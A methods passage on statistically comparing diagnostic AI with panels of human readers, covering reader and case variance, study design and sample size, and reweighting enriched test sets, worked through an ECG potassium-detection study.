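Dev Chakraborty's *Chapter 10 Standalone CAD* works through a real example in which nine radiologists and an older detection program read mammograms from 80 women with cancer and 120 without. The program's AUC was 0.817 and the radiologists' average was 0.849, a gap of 0.032.

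The radiologists' AUCs had a variance of 0.000878. Dividing by nine and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.010. If this were the only source of random variation, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 0.009 to 0.055, with a p-value of 0.012. Adding Chakraborty's estimate of *C*, 0.000924, before taking the square root raises the standard error to 0.032. The interval then runs from −0.031 to 0.094, and the p-value rises to 0.32. The radiologists' apparent lead could easily be due to which mammograms were in the set.

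Studies of networks more often make the reverse mistake of accounting for variation among cases but not among readers. DeLong's test, the standard way to compare two AUCs measured on the same patients, estimates how much the AUCs would vary with new patients but treats the readers as fixed. A bootstrap that resamples only cases does the same, since every resample contains the same six cardiologists.

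Suppose a network's AUC is 0.05 higher than the average of six cardiologists. The standard error from cases is 0.020, and the cardiologists' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.06. If we count only the error from cases, the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.09, and the network seems clearly better. The choice of readers adds a standard error of 0.06/√6, or 0.024. The combined standard error is √(0.020² + 0.024²), or 0.032, and the interval now runs from −0.01 to 0.11. It should be wider still, because six people are too few to estimate well how much cardiologists vary.

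This omission still appears in new work. *FOCUS* (2026) presents a model for diagnosing brain and spinal tissue during surgery. It compared the model with the mean of six readers by randomly reversing the difference between them, case by case, 10,000 times. The readers stayed the same throughout, so the p-values apply only to those six people. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer make the same criticism of an earlier chest X-ray study that used a bootstrap over cases.

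Treating readers as fixed is legitimate if the question is only about those readers, as when a hospital compares a network with its own cardiologists. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes software that lets investigators treat either readers or cases as fixed. But the claim that a network outperforms "cardiologists" extends to cardiologists who weren't in the study.

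### Testing one algorithm against a panel

Most methods for multi-reader studies were designed to compare two kinds of image, with each radiologist reading both. A standalone algorithm doesn't fit this design because it gives one set of scores and isn't a sample from a population of similar algorithms. To make it fit, one group of researchers copied the algorithm's scores once for each radiologist, as if several identical readers had produced them. Chakraborty instead subtracts the algorithm's AUC from each radiologist's and tests whether the average difference is zero. The two methods gave the same p-value on his data, but the copied scores led the software to estimate no variation between radiologists, so he warns against using those estimates to plan another study.

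Several recent studies have used methods that account for variation among both readers and cases. *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025) used DeLong's method for the interval around the algorithm's own AUC, where no readers are involved. For the comparison with dentists' readings, it used the Obuchowski-Rockette-Hillis framework, the family of methods to which Chakraborty's belongs. DeLong's method can also be used within such a framework. Smith and Hillis's software, described in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Analysis of Variance*, offers it as one way to estimate how cases make the readers' AUCs vary together, while a separate part of the model handles differences between readers.

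The largest recent comparison is PANORAMA, described in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025). An AI system and 68 radiologists from 12 countries read CT scans from 391 patients, 144 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The researchers registered their plan in advance in *The PANORAMA Study Protocol*. They tested first for non-inferiority, defined as an AUC at most 0.05 below the radiologists' average, and then for superiority. The system passed both tests, with an AUC of 0.92 (0.89–0.94) against 0.88 (0.85–0.91). The p-value for superiority was 0.001, which is consistent with the overlap between the two intervals. Both sides read the same patients, so an unusually hard set of scans would tend to lower both AUCs, and the difference between them is therefore more certain than either one.

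A non-inferiority result depends heavily on the margin. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, software at its preset threshold had a sensitivity of 95%, compared with 99% for the original radiologists, and a specificity of 67%, compared with 73%. The software was worse on both measures but still met the study's preset margin for non-inferiority. Whether a loss of a few points is acceptable is a medical judgment that investigators need to defend before they see the results.

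Yes-or-no answers need different methods. *Visualizing the Invisible* (2026), which tested whether coloring mammograms helps radiologists, used logistic regression that allowed for each reader's general tendency and each case's difficulty. It fitted one model to the positive cases to compare sensitivity and another to the negative cases to compare specificity. Because these models assume that coloring has the same effect on every radiologist, the result can still look too certain if it helps some much more than others. *MRMCbinary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) offers another method for comparing sensitivities and specificities, but its description limits it to studies in which every reader reads every case, and it compares ways of reading rather than an algorithm with a panel.

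When experts define the truth, as they do for heart rhythms, investigators can ask whether the algorithm could replace one of the experts. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a study of seizure detection in newborns, describes a test that replaces each expert in turn with the algorithm and measures how much the group's agreement changes. It also examines a test that compares the algorithm's agreement with the majority of experts to the experts' agreement with each other. The algorithm passes this second test if the two confidence intervals overlap, which is more likely in small studies because their intervals are wider.

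### How many readers and how many ECGs

*Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes a typical radiology study as having 4 to 10 readers and 25 to 100 cases of each kind. Whether it is better to add readers or cases depends on the variance components. Dendumrongsup and colleagues argue that once a radiologist has read 20 cases, investigators learn more by having another radiologist read the same cases than by giving the first one 20 more.

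Chakraborty's data support the opposite conclusion. His figures imply that *R* is about 0.00040, *C* 0.00092 and *I* 0.00048. If *C* and *I* halve when the number of cases doubles, the standard error of the gap would be as follows.

| Radiologists | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 200 | 0.032 |
| 18 | 200 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 400 | 0.023 |
| 18 | 400 | 0.022 |

Doubling the number of radiologists hardly improves the precision of the comparison. The algorithm's AUC depends only on the cases, so adding readers cannot average out the chance error that comes from which cases were sampled. The number of readers would matter more in a study where clinicians differ more from one another, which is likely when they have never learned to recognize the condition.

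In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case. Dendumrongsup and colleagues classified 47 of their 51 studies as fully crossed. In a split-plot study, investigators divide the readers and the cases into groups, and each group of readers reads only its own group of cases. VIPER used this design, and Gallas and colleagues say it let them run all five of their reader studies for the cost of two fully crossed studies without losing precision.

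Suppose 12 cardiologists and 200 ECGs, 80 of them positive, are available. With Chakraborty's variance components, the standard error of the gap is about 0.032 if every cardiologist reads every ECG (a crossed design). If the investigators instead split the ECGs into four groups of 50 and assign three cardiologists to each (a split-plot design), the standard error is about 0.033, and each cardiologist reads 50 ECGs instead of 200. The two are close because the extra readings in the crossed design mostly repeat information about ECGs that other cardiologists have already read. If the cardiologists are willing to read 200 ECGs each and the hospital can supply 800 with the same mix, a split-plot design would cut the standard error to about 0.017.

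*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) took the idea to its limit by having only one person read each image case. The researchers wanted to show that a computer model performed similarly to human readers. They calculated that a study with four readers would need about 630 cases to reach their target standard error of 0.0155, and they used 640.

Splitting means that readers in different groups see different cases, so a difference between two cardiologists may reflect their ECGs rather than their skill. With a rare condition, one group could also end up with most of the difficult positives unless the investigators balance the groups by severity. Each reader also needs enough positives and negatives to estimate an individual AUC. Gallas and colleagues suggest at least 20 of each per reader, and a similar workload for everyone. The four-group design above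 just meets this minimum, with 20 positives and 30 negatives per reader. VIPER's lowest-prevalence study fell slightly short, with an average of 18 cancers per radiologist, and the digoxin competition fell well short, with 13 positives.

Meeting the rule doesn't make an individual cardiologist's result precise. If a cardiologist with a true AUC of 0.85 reads 20 positives and 20 negatives, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the estimated AUC a standard error of 0.062, or a 95% margin of error of about ±0.12. Readings from a set of that size can contribute to a reliable group average, but we can't tell from them which cardiologists did better than the network.

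## Recalculating results for ordinary patients: the potassium study

If a paper reports an enriched study's results by stratum, anyone can recalculate them for ordinary patients. In their 2020 potassium study, Lin and colleagues gave each clinician's sensitivity for severe and for milder cases. They also ran their network, ECG12Net, on all 13,222 ECGs in their test set, so we can compare the network's recalculated result with a measured one. The network is now of historical interest, but the study is still a good worked example.

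### The contest and the larger test set

High blood potassium tends to make the T wave tall and pointed, and later widens the QRS complex. Low potassium tends to flatten the T wave. Lin and colleagues trained an 82-layer network on 46,692 emergency ECGs, each paired with a blood test, to estimate the potassium concentration. They counted an estimate of 3.5 millimoles per liter (mmol/L) or less as low and 5.5 or more as high. A second version also received eight measurements from the ECG machine, such as heart rate, but was no more accurate overall. The figures here come from the version that used only the tracing.

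The contest used 300 ECGs, 60 from each of five potassium bands: severely low (2.5 or less), mildly low, normal, mildly high and severely high (6.5 or more). The readers were three emergency physicians, two cardiologists and a chief resident in cardiology. They had no information about the patients and judged from each ECG whether potassium was low, normal or high.

The sensitivities in the paper's abstract, 96.7% for low potassium and 83.3% for high potassium, apply only to the severe cases. The network's sensitivity was 67.5% across all 120 ECGs with low potassium and the same across the 120 with high potassium.

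| Network's result | 300 contest ECGs | 13,222 test ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Low potassium: prevalence | 40% | 22.7% |
| Low potassium: sensitivity | 67.5% | 50.7% |
| Low potassium: specificity | 93.3% | 81.6% |
| High potassium: prevalence | 40% | 2.8% |
| High potassium: sensitivity | 67.5% | 50.8% |
| High potassium: specificity | 97.8% | 96.0% |

### Potassium networks since 2020

The same group later reported an average error of 0.365 mmol/L over 34,803 emergency visits in *Point-of-care artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for dyskalemia* (Lin, Chau and colleagues, 2022), compared with 0.531 for ECG12Net on its 2020 test set. The later study's AUC was 0.966 for severely high potassium and 0.950 for severely low potassium.

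Some newer networks need only one lead, which a handheld recorder or smartwatch can supply. *Artificial intelligence-enabled single-lead ECG for non-invasive hyperkalemia detection* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Pocket-K. Its AUC for high potassium was 0.936 in internal testing, 0.858 on later patients from the same hospital and 0.808 at a second hospital. When the researchers counted only concentrations of 6.0 or more as positive, the AUC rose to 0.940 for the later patients and 0.861 at the second hospital.

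Low potassium is harder to detect. *Comparison of an AI-enabled single-lead ECG monitor and point-of-care testing* (Chiang, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) followed 29 patients during dialysis. The single-lead model had an AUC of 0.722 for low potassium, while a bedside blood test had 0.996.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation* (Kaur, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies. AUCs were often between the high 0.8s and the mid-0.9s for high potassium, but frequently below 0.8 for low potassium. The reviewers rated only four studies at low overall risk of bias, and enrichment was a recurring concern. Several small studies that used artificially balanced or augmented data reported accuracies of 96% to 98%, which the reviewers attributed largely to favorable test conditions.

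### Why ECG12Net did worse on ordinary patients

In the reader study, 120 of the 180 negatives for detecting low potassium had high potassium. These were easy negatives, because to call one of them low, the network would have had to underestimate the concentration by at least 2 mmol/L, almost four times its average error.

The network wrongly called 12 of the 180 negatives low. Suppose all 12 were among the 60 normal ECGs. Its specificity would then be 80% on normal ECGs and 100% on those with high potassium. In the larger test set, normal ECGs made up 96.4% of the negatives, so the expected specificity there is:

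0.964 × 80% + 0.036 × 100% = 80.7%

If 11 of the 12 errors were on normal ECGs, the expected figure would be 82.3%, close to the measured 81.6%. Lin and colleagues do not report the expected figure, which is reconstructed from the published totals. The network probably read normal ECGs about equally well in both sets, and the contest had few of them.

The fall in sensitivity depends on how many of the positives were severe. The main article doesn't give that number for the test set, but its percentages limit the possible values. Lin and colleagues took 60 contest ECGs from each severe band, so the test set must have had at least 60 in each. The network found 95.6% of the severely low cases and 84.5% of the severely high ones. The smallest groups of at least 60 that fit these percentages are 68 ECGs with 65 found and 71 ECGs with 60 found. If those counts are right, severe cases made up about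 2% of the test set's low-potassium ECGs and 19% of its high-potassium ECGs, compared with half of both groups in the contest.

In the contest, the network found 38.3% of the mildly low cases and 51.7% of the mildly high ones. Weighting its results by the estimated shares gives a sensitivity of about 40% for low potassium and 58% for high potassium. The measured values were 50.7% and 50.8%. Both estimates are closer to the measured values than the contest's 67.5%, but they are still off by 11 and 7 points. Chance could explain these differences, because each group of milder cases had only 60 ECGs, which gives the network's sensitivity for each group a margin of error of about 12 points.

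### The lead over the best cardiologist

Among the clinicians, a cardiologist with nine years of experience had the best balanced accuracy for high potassium. The network found 83.3% of the severe cases and the cardiologist found 43.3%. On the milder cases they were almost equal, at 51.7% for the network and 53.3% for the cardiologist. The network's overall lead in sensitivity therefore depends almost entirely on the share of severe cases.

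| Severe share of positives | Network's sensitivity | Cardiologist's sensitivity | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the contest) | 67.5% | 48.3% | 19.2 points |
| 19% (estimate for the test set) | 57.7% | 51.4% | 6.3 points |
| 10% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 2.5 points |
| 4% | 52.9% | 52.9% | 0 |

At some hospitals, severe cases could realistically make up 10% of ECGs with high potassium. Tang and colleagues' published sensitivities and confidence intervals fit exactly if their set of later patients had 555 ECGs with high potassium, 49 of them (9%) with a concentration of 6.0 or more. The share at 6.5 or more can't be larger than that.

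But the shrinking lead in sensitivity doesn't mean that the two were equally good. The network's specificity in the contest was 97.8% and the cardiologist's was 92.8%, so the cardiologist found some of the milder cases by accepting more false alarms. If the cardiologist had matched the network's specificity, the bell-curve model roughly estimates that their sensitivity at a 10% severe share would have been about 31% instead of 52%, and the network would have led by about 24 points.

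The other five clinicians rarely read an ECG as showing high potassium. They found only 11% to 21% of the positives, with specificities of 97.8% to 100%. All six together averaged a sensitivity of 25% on severe cases and 20% on milder ones, with a specificity of 98.1%, very close to the network's. Against this average, the network's lead in sensitivity is 45 points if severe and milder cases make up equal shares of the positives, and 34 points if a tenth of the positives are severe. The lead almost vanishes only in the comparison with the sixth clinician, a cardiologist. Averaging understates what the clinicians could do, but choosing the best of six after seeing the results probably overstates it.

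Weighting by frequency also treats every missed case as equally serious. Severely high potassium can kill within hours, so a hospital might care more about the network's 40-point lead on severe cases than about any average. That lead is also the best-supported result in the comparison. The network missed ten severely high cases, and Lin and colleagues report that all six clinicians missed the same ten. The network therefore found every severe case that the cardiologist found.

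Lin and colleagues also calculated that when the network and the clinicians disagreed, the network was about 3.85 times more likely to be right. This ratio also depends on the case-mix. Only 60 of the 300 ECGs were normal, and in the larger test set, where normal ECGs were common, the network raised many false alarms for low potassium.

### Two measures that look alike

The abstract compares the network's AUC for low potassium, 0.926, with the best clinicians' performance. The best clinician on this task, a cardiologist with two years of experience, had a balanced accuracy of 0.667. Subtracting this from the AUC suggests that the network leads by 0.259.

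The two numbers aren't comparable, because the network's AUC used its full range of estimates and the clinicians gave only one answer per ECG. The network's balanced accuracy was 0.804, so its lead was 0.137, about half the lead calculated from its AUC. For high potassium, the same correction reduces the lead over the best cardiologist from 0.252 to 0.121.

Balanced accuracy also changes with case-mix. In the larger test set, the network's balanced accuracy for low potassium was 0.66, almost the same as the cardiologist's in the contest. The similar scores aren't evidence that the two were equally accurate, because the cardiologist's score would probably have changed on the larger set too.

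### From 95% to 27%

In the comparison with clinicians, the network correctly identified 81 of the 120 high-potassium ECGs and wrongly classified four others as high. Its positive predictive value was therefore 81/85, or 95%, compared with 26.9% in the larger test set.

Most of the difference comes from prevalence, but adjusting for prevalence alone would still leave the estimate far too high. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

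| Assumptions | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| Contest results at the contest's prevalence of 40% | 95% |
| Same sensitivity and specificity, prevalence of 2.8% | 47% |
| Also a severe share of 19% among positives | 43% |
| Also the specificity measured in the test set, 96.0% | 29% |
| All values as measured in the test set | 27% |

Because 972 of every 1,000 test ECGs came from patients without high potassium, even the small fall in specificity from 97.8% to 96.0% raises the number of false alarms from 22 to 39, while the network finds only 14 of the 28 patients with high potassium.

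Later networks have had the same problem. In the 2022 study of emergency visits, the positive predictive value for high potassium was 10.4% to 14.7%, at a prevalence of 1.4% to 2.1%. Kaur and colleagues cite values of 3% in an emergency department and 13.2% in intensive care. Among patients with advanced kidney disease, who have high potassium more often, the corresponding values were about 15% and 29%.

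The same calculation works for pooled results. *Meta‐Analysis on the Diagnostic Performance of AI in ECG for Hyperkalemia Detection*, by Keramas, Didagelos and colleagues, combined nine studies and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 75%. These figures imply a positive predictive value of 9% at a prevalence of 2.8%, and 70% at a prevalence of 40%.

A high negative predictive value can be misleading when few patients have the condition. ECG12Net's was 98.5% for high potassium in the test set, but 97.2% of the ECGs came from patients without high potassium. Calling every ECG negative would therefore have given a negative predictive value of 97.2%.

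### The general method

There are two ways to carry out this kind of recalculation. In stratum weighting, we multiply the result in each stratum by that stratum's share of the target population and add up the products:

sensitivity = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) × sensitivity in stratum *i*

specificity = Σⱼ *q*(*j*) × specificity in stratum *j*

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of the target population's positives in stratum *i*, and *q*(*j*) is the share of its negatives in stratum *j*. Calculating the AUC requires a result for every pair of strata, as in the mixture formula. The new sensitivity and specificity, together with the target population's prevalence, then give the predictive values.

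In inverse-probability weighting, each case's weight is 1 divided by its probability of selection, such as 3.48 for each sampled negative in the blood-clot study. The table applies this method to the potassium study, using the estimated counts for the severe bands.

| Band | Test-set ECGs | Contest ECGs | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely low | 68 | 60 | 1.13 |
| Mildly low | 2,933 | 60 | 48.9 |
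| Normal | 9,851 | 60 | 164 |
| Mildly high | 299 | 60 | 4.98 |
| Severely high | 71 | 60 | 1.18 |

The network found 50 severely high and 31 mildly high cases, which represent about 213 of the 370 high-potassium ECGs in the test set (50 × 1.18 + 31 × 4.98). That is 58%, the same result as stratum weighting.

Calculating the positive predictive value also requires knowing which bands the four false alarms came from. If three came from the normal band and one from the mildly low band, they represent 3 × 164 + 49, or 541 false alarms, and the positive predictive value is 213 / (213 + 541), or 28%. If all four were normal, it is 25%. If all four were mildly low, it is 52%. The measured value of 26.9% suggests that most of them were normal.

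For a simple sample like this one, the two methods give the same answer. Inverse-probability weighting is more convenient when selection depended on several characteristics, because each case can have its own weight. For an AUC, the weight of each positive-negative pair is the product of the two cases' weights. Stratum weighting is easier to apply to a different population, such as another hospital, because only the strata's shares need to change.

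### What weighting cannot fix

Small strata make the recalculated results imprecise. In the contest, one emergency physician with 13 years of experience raised no false alarms for high potassium, so that physician's weighted positive predictive value is 100%. But a physician who raises no false alarms on 60 normal ECGs could easily have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 5% on such ECGs. That rate would produce about 37 false alarms among 1,000 patients like those in the test set. The physician would find only about five of the 28 patients with high potassium in that group, so the positive predictive value could be as low as 13%.

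The network's lead over the best cardiologist is also much less certain after reweighting. When severe cases make up 10% of the mix, the 60 milder cases carry 90% of the weight. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the network's lead is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −14 to 19. With equal shares of severe and milder cases, the lead is 19 points, with an interval from about 7 to 31.

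Weighting also requires results for every stratum, and papers often report only totals. Lin and colleagues report sensitivity by severity but don't report specificity by potassium band. The cardiologist with the best result for low potassium wrongly called 39 of the 180 negatives low. At least one of the 39 had severely high potassium, because the paper describes such an ECG that all the clinicians called low. If the other 38 were all normal, the cardiologist's specificity at the test set's mix would be 39%. If all 39 had high potassium, it would be 99%. The network's specificity was 81.6%, so we can't tell from the published totals which would raise fewer false alarms among ordinary patients.

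Lin and colleagues included only emergency patients, and they excluded blood samples with burst red cells, which can make potassium look too high. Reweighting can't make up for a group that was never sampled, so the results can't be adjusted to represent people who record an ECG at home with a watch.

Patients in the same potassium band can also differ from one population to another. Among people without high potassium at the second hospital in the Pocket-K study, Tang and colleagues found chronic kidney disease in 3.2% of those whose ECGs the network rated high-risk and 1.2% of those whose ECGs it rated low-risk. For heart failure, the figures were 4.4% and 1.3%. A clinic with many kidney patients might therefore see more false alarms than would be expected from potassium bands alone. Investigators could also divide each band by kidney disease, but that would spread the same 300 ECGs over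 ten strata instead of five.

Finally, weighting changes how much each answer counts but not the answer itself. Four fifths of the contest ECGs had abnormal potassium, compared with about a quarter of those in the test set, so clinicians might use different thresholds at work. There, they would also usually know whether a patient was on dialysis, which makes high potassium much more likely. If clinicians in the contest had rated how strongly they suspected abnormal potassium, investigators could have recalculated their results at several thresholds. Investigators would still have to observe clinicians reading ECGs in the emergency department to find out which threshold they use in practice.
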